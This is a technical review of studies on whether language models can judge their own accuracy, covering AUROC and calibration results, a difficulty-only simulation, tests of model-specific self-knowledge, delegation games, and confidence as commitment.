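### A favourable result in medicine

Griot and colleagues had argued that language models lack the self-knowledge that medicine requires. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) obtained a much better result with a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. He wrote 45 descriptions of fictional elderly patients whose symptoms pointed to Alzheimer's disease or to depression. The evidence varied in strength (strong, moderate or evenly balanced) and in quality (clear, conflicting or incomplete). The model gave a diagnosis and a confidence level for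 each case under three versions of the prompt.

On the 108 trials that had a right answer, the model was correct 93.5% of the time, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.876. Its ECE was 0.151, mostly because its confidence was too low, averaging 78%. Its confidence rose with the strength of the evidence and fell when information was missing. It was still higher on right answers after Nazzal adjusted for the strength of the evidence and the wording of the prompt.

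Like GPT-4's 0.40, this AUROC is based on few errors. An accuracy of 93.5% means seven errors, all on patients with moderate evidence of Alzheimer's. Five occurred when the evidence was conflicting and two when it was incomplete. Each of these conditions had three cases, each shown three times, so the seven errors come from at most six patients.

On the conflicting cases, the model got only four of nine trials right, with a mean confidence of 73%. It was overconfident by 28 points there, though underconfident by 15 points overall. A doctor who had learned to treat the model as cautious would have trusted its answers too much for these patients.

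### Which models fail at what

Language models do not generally judge their overall performance better than their single answers. ChatGPT-3.5's football predictions, Gemini 1.0 Ultra's Oscar predictions and Claude Sonnet 3.7's answers about the university did combine good overall calibration with poor discrimination between right and wrong answers. So did GPT-4's answers on school maths, where Xiong and colleagues (2023) recorded 100% confidence in every answer. But the football and Oscar results come from fewer than 150 predictions each, and in all these cases the model's usual confidence happened to be close to its score.

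The reverse is at least as common. GPT-4.1 nano separated its right diagnoses from its wrong ones well but was too cautious. Gemini 1.5 Flash had some idea which sketches it had recognised but enormously overestimated how many. After the sketching game, ChatGPT-4 had an AUROC of 0.76 but also overestimated its total by 18 points. Kim and Kang report averages that show the same combination, with passable ranking of answers (AUROC 0.70) but very poor calibration (ECE 0.43).

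On the trivia and university questions, ChatGPT-4o failed both to estimate its score accurately and to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Claude Haiku 3.5 also failed at both on the university questions. Models rarely succeeded at both, but ChatGPT-4 did before the sketching game, when it overestimated its score by less than four points.

These traits vary by task, even within one model. Gemini 1.5 Flash told its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well when guessing at sketches and less well on trivia, and ChatGPT-3.5 did far better on the Oscars than on football. Overconfidence is the most regular pattern, appearing in most of the overall estimates in the table, in GPT-4's answers about Japan, and in the advance predictions that Barkan and colleagues collected for programming tasks. Discrimination was poor mainly on tasks where the model was close to guessing, and there meta-d′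 would probably be low because little separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The ratings given by GPT-5, DeepSeek and Mistral, such as "4 out of 5", and the keep-or-withdraw choices of the newer models in the battery can't be placed in this scheme because they aren't probabilities.

A model could get a good AUROC by judging how hard each question is for anyone, without detecting whether its own answer is right. Cash and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4 with people on each word in the sketching game. ChatGPT-4 and people found the same words difficult, with a correlation of 0.87 between their accuracies, and their confidence correlated at 0.88. Much of ChatGPT-4's AUROC of 0.76 could therefore have come from ratings that reflected only how hard each drawing was to recognise.

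## Knowing that a question is hard and knowing that one's answer is wrong

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to show how well a confidence score can do without depending on the answer. Each of 100,000 questions has a difficulty d, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A simulated model answers each question ten times, and each answer is right with probability 1 − d. A confidence estimator gives all ten answers a confidence of 1 − d without reading them.

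### What difficulty alone can achieve

Let c stand for the reported confidence, 1 − d. A share c of the answers with confidence c is right, by construction, so the estimator is perfectly calibrated. Its expected squared error at confidence c is

c(1 − c)² + (1 − c)c² = c(1 − c).

Since all values of c are equally common, the Brier score is the average of c − c² between 0 and 1, which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Murphy's formula gives the same result. The uncertainty term is 1/4, the reliability term is 0, and the resolution term is the variance of c, 1/12.

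For the AUROC, note that right answers cluster at high confidence and wrong ones at low confidence. The density of c is 2c among right answers and 2(1 − c) among wrong ones. A random wrong answer therefore has a confidence below c with probability 2c − c², and

AUROC = ∫₀¹ 2c(2c − c²) dc = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6.

The simulation produced 0.17 and 0.83, as expected. An AUROC of 0.83 is better than the 0.76 of the Japanese volunteers who rated their own answers about Japan. Even an estimator that outputs 1 with probability 1 − d and 0 otherwise reaches 0.67.

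All of this discrimination comes from comparing answers to different questions. The ten answers to any one question all get the same score, so the AUROC among them is 0.5. Such a score would still help someone decide which questions to look up, because it flags the ones the model usually gets wrong. It would not help them pick the best of ten answers to the same question.

The result also depends on the wide spread of difficulty. If d varied only between 0.4 and 0.6, the estimator would still be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.57. A test that mixes trivial and impossible questions can therefore make a model look good at judging its answers when it only recognises which questions are very easy or very hard.

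Real models don't have access to d, and their difficulty ratings can be poor. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, showed 21 models exam questions with the correct answers and asked how hard students would find them. The models also took the exams without seeing the answers. Their difficulty ratings predicted their own errors with an average AUROC of only 0.56, and the best model, GPT-5, reached 0.67. Li and colleagues call this "metacognitive blindness", but the models were rating difficulty for students, and questions that are hard for students are often easy for models. More than 90% of the models solved 70% of the medical questions that students found hardest. On the medical exam, the rank correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models was 0.13.

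### Self-knowledge specific to one model

In the simulation, d is the chance that this particular model fails. A real model's confidence might track d because it reflects that model's own weaknesses, or only because it reflects what language models in general find hard, and AUROC can't distinguish the two.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Both get the same 50 right and the same 30 wrong, and each gets right the ten of the remaining 20 that the other gets wrong. When asked in advance whether they can answer each question, both say yes to the first 50 and the last 20, and no to the other 30. Each model's predictions have an AUROC of 0.875 for its own results. But because the two models make identical predictions, each model's predictions are just as accurate for the other model, and they don't indicate which of the last 20 questions either model will get right.

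Moran and Whiting looked for evidence of more specific self-knowledge in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. "Individuated metacognition" is their term for a model's ability to assess its own capabilities on each question, without attempting it, beyond what a signal shared with other models explains. A shared signal is good enough for abstaining on hard questions. But choosing between two equally good models, or giving more weight to the more confident one, requires confidence that is specific to each model.

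They tested 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks. These were SQuAD (general knowledge), MMLU-Pro (academic and professional subjects), LegalBench (clauses in contracts), MATH (competition problems), Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) and SciCode (scientific programming). For most questions, they held back something helpful, such as a Wikipedia passage, the answer options or a worked solution, and asked the model once whether it could answer correctly without this help. In a second version, they told the model that it had answered correctly with the help and asked whether it could have done so without it.

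To compare the verdicts of different models, they had to allow for some models saying yes far more often than others. Suppose one model says yes to 80% of questions and another to 30%, and the second model's 30% all lie within the first model's 80%. The two could rank the questions in the same order and differ only in how confident they must be to say yes. Yet the ordinary correlation between their verdicts would be 0.33. The *tetrachoric correlation* corrects for this. It assumes that each model has a hidden degree of confidence in each question, distributed along a bell curve, and says yes when that confidence is above some threshold. It then finds the correlation between the two models' hidden confidences that would produce the observed number of questions to which both say yes. In this example, that correlation would be 1.

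Factor analysis of these correlations finds the single scale that best accounts for the agreement among the models. This shared factor explained 55% of the variance in confidence on SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro. Moran and Whiting conclude that on factual questions the models' confidence reflects a shared scale of difficulty, and that the models differ mainly in their thresholds. The evidence for a single scale is weaker elsewhere. On LegalBench the first factor explained 36% of the variance and the second 31%. The bell-curve assumption failed on the maths and programming benchmarks, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

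### Whether the more confident model does better

Models that share a sense of which questions are hard may also know something about their own abilities. Moran and Whiting tested for this using what they call pairwise calibration, which is whether model A does better than model B on questions that A says it can answer and B says it can't.

The reason this removes the shared signal is clearest from a covariance. Let P be 1 when a model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 when it says yes and 0 otherwise. Over a set of questions,

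cov(P_A − P_B, C_A − C_B) = cov(P_A, C_A) + cov(P_B, C_B) − cov(P_A, C_B) − cov(P_B, C_A).

The first two terms measure how well each model's verdicts predict whether its own answers are right, and the last two measure how well they predict whether the other model's answers are right. For the two models with 60 right answers each, all four terms equal 0.18 and the total is zero.

Moran and Whiting report Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between −1 and 1, instead of a covariance. It measures how consistently, across pairs of questions, the one with the larger difference in confidence also has the larger difference in success. Averaged over all pairs of models, τ was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. These values are tiny, but significantly higher than those obtained by randomly shuffling the verdicts and results, which averaged about zero.

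A second kind of shuffle kept each verdict with its result but moved each model's verdict-result pairs to random questions. This preserves how well each model's verdicts predict its own success and removes any overlap between models, so the last two terms of the formula disappear. In the example, the total would rise from 0 to 0.36. In the real data, τ also rose well above its observed value on every benchmark except MATH. So most of the information in a model's verdicts about its own success applies equally to other models.

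Even the small positive τ may not reflect specific self-knowledge. Suppose model A is stronger than model B and both can roughly estimate their overall accuracy. On questions of medium difficulty, A correctly predicts that it will succeed and B correctly predicts that it will fail. This makes τ positive even though both models judge only how hard the question is in general. If this fully explains the positive τ, it should vanish when the two models are equally accurate, as it did on every benchmark except MATH.

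On MATH the effect came from pairs of one reasoning model, trained to work through problems at length before replying, and one model without such training. The median τ for these pairs was 0.129, while τ was not significant for pairs of the same type. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often tried to solve it. A simple program counted a reply as an attempt if it had at least three of five features: mathematical notation, numbered steps, words such as "substitute" or "simplify", phrases such as "which gives", and a length of more than 120 words.

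### Disputed questions and the average verdict

The shared sense of difficulty is not very accurate either. Moran and Whiting gave every question one score for the models' shared confidence and another for their shared performance. Across all SQuAD questions, the two scores correlated at 0.59. The correlation fell to 0.23 when they kept only contentious questions, on which between 10% and 90% of the models succeeded and between 10% and 90% said yes. The same restriction lowered the correlation from 0.43 to 0.08 on Omni-MATH and from 0.21 to zero on MATH.

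Some of this drop is automatic, because removing the easiest and hardest questions leaves less difference in difficulty to detect. Even the simulated estimator, which reports 1 − d exactly, falls from an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.77 if only questions with d between 0.1 and 0.9 remain. But when models judged after the fact whether they could have solved the MATH problems without help, the correlation fell only from 0.36 to 0.34. The paper's SQuAD counts are also inconsistent, with 1,015 contentious questions in the appendix but only 1,000 questions in total in the main text.

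To examine single models more closely, the researchers picked one or two for each benchmark and used the share of yeses in 20 repeated verdicts as a graded score. The table compares the AUROC of this score with that of the average verdict of all the models. The last column gives the AUROC of a simple statistical classifier trained to predict the model's success from features such as length and hedging words, taken from the question and from the explanation the model gave before its verdict.

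| Benchmark | Model | Own verdicts | Average of all models | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

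In six of the seven rows, the average verdict predicted a model's success better than the model's own verdicts did, and in the seventh they were practically equal. This is weak evidence against specific self-knowledge, because averaging over many models cancels their individual mistakes. The average could therefore beat a model that had some private information but judged noisily. A better test would be whether adding a model's own verdict to the average improves the prediction. The researchers also chose models whose accuracy and confidence were close to the median, and the average probably describes such models best.

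The classifier beat the models' own verdicts on LegalBench, MATH and MMLU-Pro, and for Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD. Its most informative feature was the length of the model's explanation, and longer explanations predicted failure. Unlike the models, the classifier was trained on examples of right and wrong answers. On LegalBench it scored 0.66 using only the text of the questions.

### How strong the argument is

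The case against individuated metacognition is roughly that models have no significant knowledge of their own particular abilities. If they had it, then when two equally accurate models disagreed about whether they could answer a question, the one that said yes should do better more often than not. Yes/no verdicts would reveal such knowledge, and the benchmarks measure real differences in what the models can do. But the model that says yes has no such advantage except on MATH, where the reasoning models gain it by solving the problem rather than by assessing themselves.

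The opening premise holds only if the differences between models are predictable. If two models each have a 50% chance of answering a disputed question correctly and only one does, even a model that knew its chances perfectly could not have predicted this. Moran and Whiting removed the randomness from sampling, but answers can still depend on incidental features of the prompt. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) reports that, in a different experiment with a similar range of models, nearly 30% of answers changed when the same question appeared in a new context. Nobody has measured how large τ could be for a model with perfect self-knowledge, so it is hard to know how far 0.037 falls short.

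A single yes or no also doesn't show how sure a model is. If one model is 95% sure and another 60% sure, both may say yes, and the comparison then shows no difference between them. Moran and Whiting chose yes-or-no verdicts partly because models from different companies use numerical scales differently. They acknowledge that one verdict without sampling randomness can hide a slight preference. The 20 repeated verdicts would have measured pairwise calibration better, but they collected these for only one or two models per benchmark.

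The timing of the judgement limits the conclusion more. In the main version, the model judges the question before it has an answer, and in the other version it imagines having had less help. Neither version tests whether the model can tell that an answer it has just given is wrong. A model that can't predict which questions it will fail could still notice a mistake after answering, although confidence given at that point is biased towards the answer. Servajean and Servajean found high metacognitive efficiency for GPT-5, which rated each answer it gave. This doesn't establish that GPT-5 noticed its own mistakes, because a film review of mixed tone is hard for any model, and that shared difficulty could produce the same result.

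Ambiguous questions are another weakness. A SQuAD question may be unanswerable without its Wikipedia passage, and an MMLU-Pro question that begins "which of the following" needs its options. Such a question strengthens the shared factor if all models fail it and predict that they will. If success depends on guessing what the question's writer meant, the question adds noise to the differences between models and pulls τ towards zero. Both effects favour the researchers' conclusion, and they acknowledge that removing the context probably made the problem worse.

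Whether solving the problem should count as self-assessment depends on the purpose. Solving it defeats the point when a router is deciding whether an attempt is worth paying for. For a reader who wants to know whether to trust an answer, working through the problem again is a good check, as it is when people check their sums. Moran and Whiting's definition excludes solving the problem because they want to know whether a model can assess its abilities without using them. But their prompt asked for a brief explanation before the verdict, so the model could have attempted the problem there.

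Their account of MATH doesn't explain why pairs of reasoning models didn't show a positive τ as well. If reasoning models judge themselves by trying the problem, a model whose attempt fails should answer "no" more often than one whose attempt succeeds, which would make τ positive. Perhaps such models fail too rarely on these problems, or answer "yes" too readily, for the effect to be visible.

A narrower claim still holds despite these objections. Single yes/no predictions, mostly made before answering, contain little information specific to the model making them.

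### Evidence from what models do

Ackerman avoided self-reports and adapted a method from animal research, in which a monkey or a rat can decline a trial when it is unsure. The goal of his Delegate Game is for a model and its teammate to get as many questions right as possible. The model first receives 50 earlier questions with a record of which ones the teammate got right. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it is likely to get wrong.

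He tested 17 models on graduate-level science questions and obscure factual questions, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer form. An earlier test on the same questions had shown which ones each model found hard. To exclude decisions based on superficial signs of difficulty, he controlled for the question's topic, length, answer type and share of non-alphabetic characters, and for human difficulty ratings where these existed. For models whose token probabilities are available, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

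After these controls, many models still tended to answer the questions they had got right before and delegate the others. The partial correlation (the correlation left after the controls) was at most 0.3. But correctness is a crude measure of uncertainty, because it counts a lucky guess as knowledge. Ackerman also used the entropy of the token probabilities in the earlier test, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option and high when it spreads it across several. Delegation correlated more strongly with entropy, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better.

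The effect shrank but did not disappear in a version of the game where the model first chose only between answering and delegating. This suggests that the effect does not come entirely from possible answers competing with the "delegate" option to be the next token, which would require no assessment of uncertainty. The same models' confidence ratings were more closely tied to superficial signs of difficulty than their decisions in the game were, and mostly less closely tied to entropy. Asking a model how sure it is may therefore understate how much information about its uncertainty it can use in its decisions.

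The models didn't use this ability very well. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5's team scored higher than both the model and its teammate did alone, by 5.4 points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers although they were better than average at those.

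In a second game, Ackerman showed a model a question from the earlier test, told it that its previous answer was wrong and asked for a different one, without showing the previous answer. To comply, the model had to work out what it would have said. He compared how often answers changed with how often they changed in a neutral version, where the model was told that its previous answer had been "lost in transmission". The best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, passed every check on both question sets. They did better than guessing, favoured the option that had been their second choice and did not become more erratic.

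These results contradict Moran and Whiting less directly than they seem to. Ackerman controlled for what people find hard but not for what other models find hard, and the student exams show how different these can be. So the signal behind delegation may be real and internal, but similar in every model. Adding other models' success rate on each question to his controls would test this. The same doubt applies to the second game, because a model could often avoid its earlier answer by avoiding the answer most models would give.

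### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's predictions about itself with those of an outside observer. The researchers trained one model to predict features of its own replies to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model on the same records of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for the outside model. For GPT-4o the figures were 49.4% and 36.6%. These gaps suggest that the models used information about themselves that the records didn't contain. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions about itself shifted towards the new behaviour.

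Without the special training, the models predicted their own behaviour poorly, and even with it they had no advantage when the task involved long outputs or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, question whether we can learn much about other models from abilities that depend on such training. They also point out that one model may predict better than another because of its training data or design, without any introspection.

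Their own experiment compared models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. Similar models predict each other well, and every model is most similar to itself. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reviews both studies and still concludes that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling other models. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) goes further and reports that leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour without special training, although the ability doesn't transfer easily between tasks.

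A reader of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a LessWrong post about the Binder study, made the simpler objection that asking a model how it would answer a question is close to asking it the question. The model may do much the same computation in both cases, which would explain why it predicts its own answers better than an outsider does. This resembles the inline solving that Moran and Whiting excluded, but without visible working.

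Even if the advantage comes from introspection, it is an advantage in predicting what a model will say, not in judging whether the answer is true. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia could predict that answer perfectly and still be wrongly certain that it is correct.

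## Confidence as commitment to an answer already given

*Read Your Own Mind* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about what a model's stated confidence represents. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that it mostly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer. For example, a model that wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia will probably keep that answer when given a chance to withdraw it. Its confidence then predicts whether it will keep the answer, but not whether the answer is correct.

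### Committing to an answer or abstaining

Kumaran, of Google DeepMind, adapted a rodent experiment for language models. In the original, the animal goes left or right depending on a mixture of odours, then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts a new trial. Its willingness to wait measures its confidence. A language model can also state its confidence, so Kumaran could compare what the model stated with its later decision.

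The model first answers a question without being told that a decision will follow. A second prompt shows it the question and its answer and asks it to choose one of ten confidence categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A third prompt shows the question and answer again, but not the rating. The model then either commits, in which case a fictitious user will see the answer, or abstains, in which case the user will see "I don't know". The standard version of this prompt warns that some questions have no correct option and adds that it's "better to be safe than sorry".

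Four models did this without reasoning first. They answered short factual questions from SimpleQA, which Kumaran converted to a four-option format, and ten-option science questions from MMLU-Pro. He also asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and calculated token confidence from the probabilities of the options. The raw probabilities were too extreme, so he softened them with a correction fitted on separate questions.

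His main measure is the *decision-truth gap*:

decision-truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness.

The AUROC for abstention is the chance that a randomly chosen answer the model committed to had higher confidence than a randomly chosen answer it abstained on. A positive gap means that confidence is a better predictor of the model's decision than of whether the answer is correct.

For the category ratings, the gap ranged from +0.05 to +0.26 across the eight combinations of model and benchmark, with a median of +0.13. For token confidence, the median gap was +0.02, and the gap exceeded 0.05 in only two combinations. Token confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the ratings.

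| Benchmark | Model | AUROC for correctness, ratings | AUROC for correctness, tokens | Abstained when right | Abstained when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 62% | 75% |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.66 | 14% | 17% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.74 | 65% | 85% |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 7% | 13% |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 78% | 85% |
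| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 2% | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.73 | 61% | 79% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 235B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 18% | 41% |

The models' decisions about whether to abstain did not predict correctness well. Every model abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, but for Gemma 4 on SimpleQA the difference was under three points. GPT-4o's decisions on SimpleQA had an AUROC of 0.60 for correctness, about the same as its ratings in ten categories.

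### Could abstention just be low confidence?

Ratings could produce a positive gap even if they express only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a rating is the model's imperfect estimate of its chance of being right, and the model abstains whenever that estimate is below a threshold. The rating then predicts almost perfectly whether the model abstains, because the decision is based on the same estimate. It predicts correctness less well, because an answer with an 80% chance of being right is still wrong one time in five.

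The simulated estimator with an AUROC of 0.83 shows how large this effect can be. It estimates only correctness, and it reports each question's true chance of success. If it abstained whenever that chance was below 50%, its AUROC for abstention would be 1 and its decision-truth gap would be +0.17. The average gap across all the models, prompts and rating formats that Kumaran tested was +0.16.

Kumaran tries to solve this problem with a second analysis, which uses token confidence as a proxy for the evidence that an answer is true. He fits a straight line that predicts each rating from the token confidence of the same answer, and keeps only the residual, the difference between the actual rating and the predicted one. He argues that if ratings are just noisy estimates of correctness, the residual is noise and should predict neither correctness nor abstention. If ratings also reflect the model's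 readiness to commit to an answer, the residual should still predict abstention.

The residual predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. The result barely changed when Kumaran also controlled for how often GPT-4o got each SimpleQA question right.

But this test can't exclude the rival reading in the form he gives it. The two accounts are

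rating = evidence + noise,

rating = evidence + readiness to commit.

In both, the second term is unrelated to correctness, and the model abstains when the rating falls below a threshold. Noise can push a rating below that threshold, so noise, too, must predict abstention. Suppose that evidence and noise follow independent bell curves of equal width and that the model abstains on the lower-rated half of its answers. The noise alone then predicts abstention with an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83, and correctness with an AUROC of 0.5. Kumaran takes this pattern as evidence for readiness to commit.

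However, the rating and the decision came from separate prompts, and these four models ran without any randomness in sampling. For the same noise to affect both, it must come from something stable in how the model judges the question and its answer. That could be a readiness to commit, but it could also be a mistaken belief about the truth. A model that overestimates its knowledge of football would rate its football answers too highly and commit to them too often, because it takes them to be right.

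In several combinations the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, and as low as 0.40, so answers with unexpectedly low ratings were right more often. Kumaran argues that the residual therefore can't be evidence of correctness that token confidence had missed. That seems right, but the residual could still reflect a mistaken belief about which answers are correct. He also grants that an inaccurate estimate of correctness can count as confidence, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

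### Token confidence as a measure of evidence

Token confidence is also an imperfect stand-in for evidence of truth. It compares the options with one another and always adds up to 100% across them, so it can't reflect doubt about all of them. A model may see four unfamiliar names, strongly prefer the second, and still doubt that any of them is right. This doubt would lower its rating and make it more likely to abstain. But every SimpleQA question had a correct option, so the doubt would be unrelated to whether its answer was correct. The rating and the decision whether to abstain would then both partly reflect this doubt, even though the model was trying to judge the truth both times.

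The warning about questions with no correct option could encourage such doubts, but it can't be the whole explanation. Without the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, and the median gap for category ratings was still +0.16.

Kumaran also did the calculation in reverse, removing from token confidence whatever the ratings could explain. The remainder predicted correctness with a median AUROC of 0.69 and abstention with a median of 0.63. The residual ratings were not reliably better at predicting abstention. The firmer finding is that token confidence contained information about correctness that the ratings lacked, which is a serious weakness in the ratings whether or not they express commitment.

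Token confidence is a much worse measure in reasoning models. Kumaran tested four of them, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, on the same two benchmarks and two harder ones. The gap for ratings was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median of +0.16. But a reasoning model has usually settled on an answer before writing it down, so the final token probabilities are nearly always extreme. On the two easier benchmarks, Kumaran therefore cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length, asked for the current answer and read the probabilities there.

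Even so, the ratings had a higher AUROC for correctness than token confidence in four of the seven combinations where he had both measures. For Qwen on MMLU-Pro, the ratings scored 0.70 and token confidence 0.54. After he controlled for token confidence and correctness, the ratings kept a median of 87% of their power to predict abstention. Because token confidence was such a weak measure, controlling for it may have left most of the model's evidence about the answer in the ratings, which would explain this result. The reasoning text also appeared in both the rating prompt and the decision prompt, so a remark such as "I'm not certain" could have affected both the rating and the decision.

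### Evidence from activations

Kumaran then looked for signs of the decision inside Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Each layer of a model computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. He recorded the activations at the token just after the answer, before the model had seen the decision prompt, and trained simple classifiers on them to predict the later decision and whether the answer was correct. In Gemma 4, the best classifier predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of about 0.66. Combining all three confidence measures gave an AUROC about 0.12 lower for the decision and about the same for correctness.

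This difference would appear under either account. The decision is the model's own behaviour, determined by the question, the answer and a fixed prompt, while correctness depends on facts that the model may not have. If the model has no information about whether an answer is right, its activations can't reveal it, however its ratings work.

The AUROC for the decision was only 0.68 at the end of the question, and Kumaran concludes that the readiness to commit mostly arises after the model has answered. But the model had not yet read the options when the question ended, so the increase to 0.94 could come partly from finding out whether one of them looks familiar.

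He also intervened on Gemma 4's activations. He subtracted the average activations for low-rated answers from those for high-rated ones to get a direction associated with high confidence, then removed the part that overlapped with a similar direction for token confidence. When he pushed the activations towards low confidence while the model was making its decision, it abstained more often. Pushing the other way had less effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 rarely abstained anyway. Pushing along the part of the token-confidence direction that didn't overlap with the ratings also changed the decisions, which agrees with an earlier study by Kumaran and four colleagues, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026).

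The intervention is good evidence that whatever distinguishes high-rated from low-rated answers inside the model also affects its decisions. An estimate of correctness compared against a threshold would have the same effect. Kumaran didn't try the intervention in Gemma 3, where the directions for ratings and token confidence were too similar to separate.

### Answers in the model's turn and in the user's

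The rating prompts in Kumaran's experiment always described the answer as the model's own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* also tests answers that seem to come from someone else. Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's. The researchers put the same answer to a multiple-choice question in either the model's turn or the user's and asked how confident the model was in it.

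Six open models, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, assigned higher confidence to an answer when it was in their own turn than when it was in the user's. The average difference was 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for verbal categories. Confidence in the four options of a question should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total was roughly 198–315% when the answers were in the model's turn and 135–243% when they were in the user's.

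This own-answer bias varies a lot between models. With percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed it too, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points for the three methods. The bias also appeared on school maths problems, on questions about common misconceptions, and on the original questions without their options. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, making a model more confident in answers from the user.

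The researchers explain the bias as a kind of self-consistency, in which the model is more confident in an answer because it would not have given that answer without good reason. This inference is sensible in normal use, because an answer in the model's turn is usually one that the model rated more probable than the alternatives. It fails in the experiment, because the researchers put all four options in the model's turn, one after another, including those the model would never have chosen. The experiment therefore measures the effect of presenting an answer as the model's own, rather than the effect of the model having produced it.

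The prompts for percentages also used "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, so some of the effect may come from this difference in wording.

Calibration was better when the answers were in the user's turn, but lower confidence ratings could account for this. One option in four is correct, so average confidence should be 25%. The totals correspond to averages of 50–79% when the answers were in the model's turn and 34–61% when they were in the user's. Because these averages are too high, almost anything that lowers the ratings will reduce the calibration error, even if the correct option is no easier to identify from them.

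Own-answer bias doesn't explain Kumaran's decision-truth gap, although it fits the idea that models stand by what they have said. The models in that study rated only their own answers. If the bias raised all those ratings by the same amount, their order would stay the same, and so would both AUROCs.

### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Keeping the question fixed and changing the answer tests more directly whether stated confidence reflects the truth of an answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, did this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions. They began the model's reply with either the correct answer from the dataset or a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The model then wrote only the probability that this answer was correct.

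The correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It received more in 32% of the pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55. When the models gave confidence in their own answers to the full sets of questions, the average AUROC was 0.70. The two AUROCs aren't strictly comparable, because the pairs include only questions that some other model got wrong. But the difference suggests that much of the 0.70 comes from separating easy questions from hard ones.

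An answer's wording affected the models' confidence more than its correctness did. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the models gave the main form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative. The main form is much closer to what the models write themselves.

On questions that a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. The prompt didn't say who had written the answers, and all of them were placed in the model's turn, so this preference is in addition to any own-answer bias. Kim and Kang suggest that the model may be agreeing with its own beliefs. An answer's content did affect confidence when the answer was absurd. For some questions that no other model had got wrong, Kim and Kang used the correct answer to a different question, and confidence in these answers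 averaged only 0.183.

### How little the rating depends on the answer

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, make the stronger claim that a model's stated confidence is nearly independent of its answer. They sampled up to 30 answers per question from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each answer, they recorded the probability the model assigned to every level of a confidence scale, such as the digits 0 to 9. They then compared these distributions for every pair of answers to the same question, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and increases as they become more different. Most divergences were close to zero, though a minority of pairs differed much more.

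Sampled answers to a factual question are often the same answer in different words, so they should receive similar confidence. A model that always puts nearly all its probability on the highest confidence level will also produce divergences near zero, even if it distinguishes the answers slightly. Kim and Kang avoided the first problem by pairing a right answer with a wrong one, and they also found only a small difference.

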